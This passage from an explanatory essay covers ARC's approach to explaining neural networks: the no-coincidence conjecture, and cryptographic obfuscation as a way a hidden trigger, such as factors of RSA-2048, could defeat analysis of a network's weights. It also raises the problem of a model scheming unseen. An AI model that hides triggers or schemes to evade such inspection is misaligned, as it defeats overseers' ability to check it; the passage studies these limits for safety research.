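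The lower figure makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also means that acceptance by $V$ doesn't prove a circuit has the property. For example, among circuits that leave their first $n$ bits unchanged and scramble the other $2n$ with no visible pattern, about 37% have the property. $V$ has to accept all of these, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the other 63%, so it would probably accept those too. An accepted explanation shows that the property isn't an outrageous coincidence, but a developer who wants a universal claim needs to know that the claim is true.

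The conjecture remains open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a reply to ARC, leans towards the view that it is false, but points out that a disproof would also prove that P ≠ NP, settling the most famous open problem in computer science. The reply also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised as far as the share of circuits with the property allows, though the running time might increase steeply. In response to a concern about the wording, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny share of random circuits had the property. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. If it's false, ARC may lose faith that neural networks can be explained in the way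 its plan requires.

### Programs that hide how they work

An obfuscator turns a program into an unintelligible one that does the same thing. Ideally, the new program's code would reveal nothing that one couldn't learn by running it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) call such code a "virtual black box" and prove that no obfuscator can produce it for every program.

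A weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, takes two programs of the same size that behave identically and disguises them so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which is which. According to ARC, most cryptographers believe that this is possible, and obfuscating a neural network this way would be enough to defeat standard analysis of its weights. Cryptographers have extended the idea to programs that differ only on a single input that is hard to find, such as Filan's imagined trigger, the factors of RSA-2048. For such programs, reading the code would be no better than testing at telling an altered program from the original.

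The protection depends on attackers having limited computing power. Volkovich (2021), in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator*, proves that an obfuscator secure even against unlimited computing power would overturn a widely held belief in complexity theory, that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Obfuscation also makes programs larger. Lu, Mazor and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, show, under a standard assumption, that a circuit with $s$ gates must grow by at least on the order of $s/\log s$ gates. A secure obfuscator may have to add far more.

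Ordinary training doesn't directly reward obfuscation, so a trained network may be much easier to read than these worst cases. But Wolfram's small automata were hard to explain even though nobody had obfuscated them.

ARC's plan to record structure during training is meant to get around obfuscation. The cryptographic argument applies to someone who receives only the finished code, and an observer who saw the program before it was scrambled knows more. ARC suspects that such a record may be closely related to a short description of how the network came about. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and the starting random numbers determine every weight in the finished network, and they fit in a short program. That program takes a very long time to run because it has to repeat the training, so ARC imagines an explanation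 made of several programs, each longer but faster than the last. ARC doesn't yet know how to construct one.

Even a complete record of training wouldn't settle what to explain. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical of the plan. One objection in the discussion of his posts is that an explanation has to cover a model's scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), even when this doesn't affect its measured performance, without spending effort on every other irrelevant detail. A single altered input presents the same difficulty. If it never comes up in training, an explanation of why the model does well on the training data can be complete without mentioning it.
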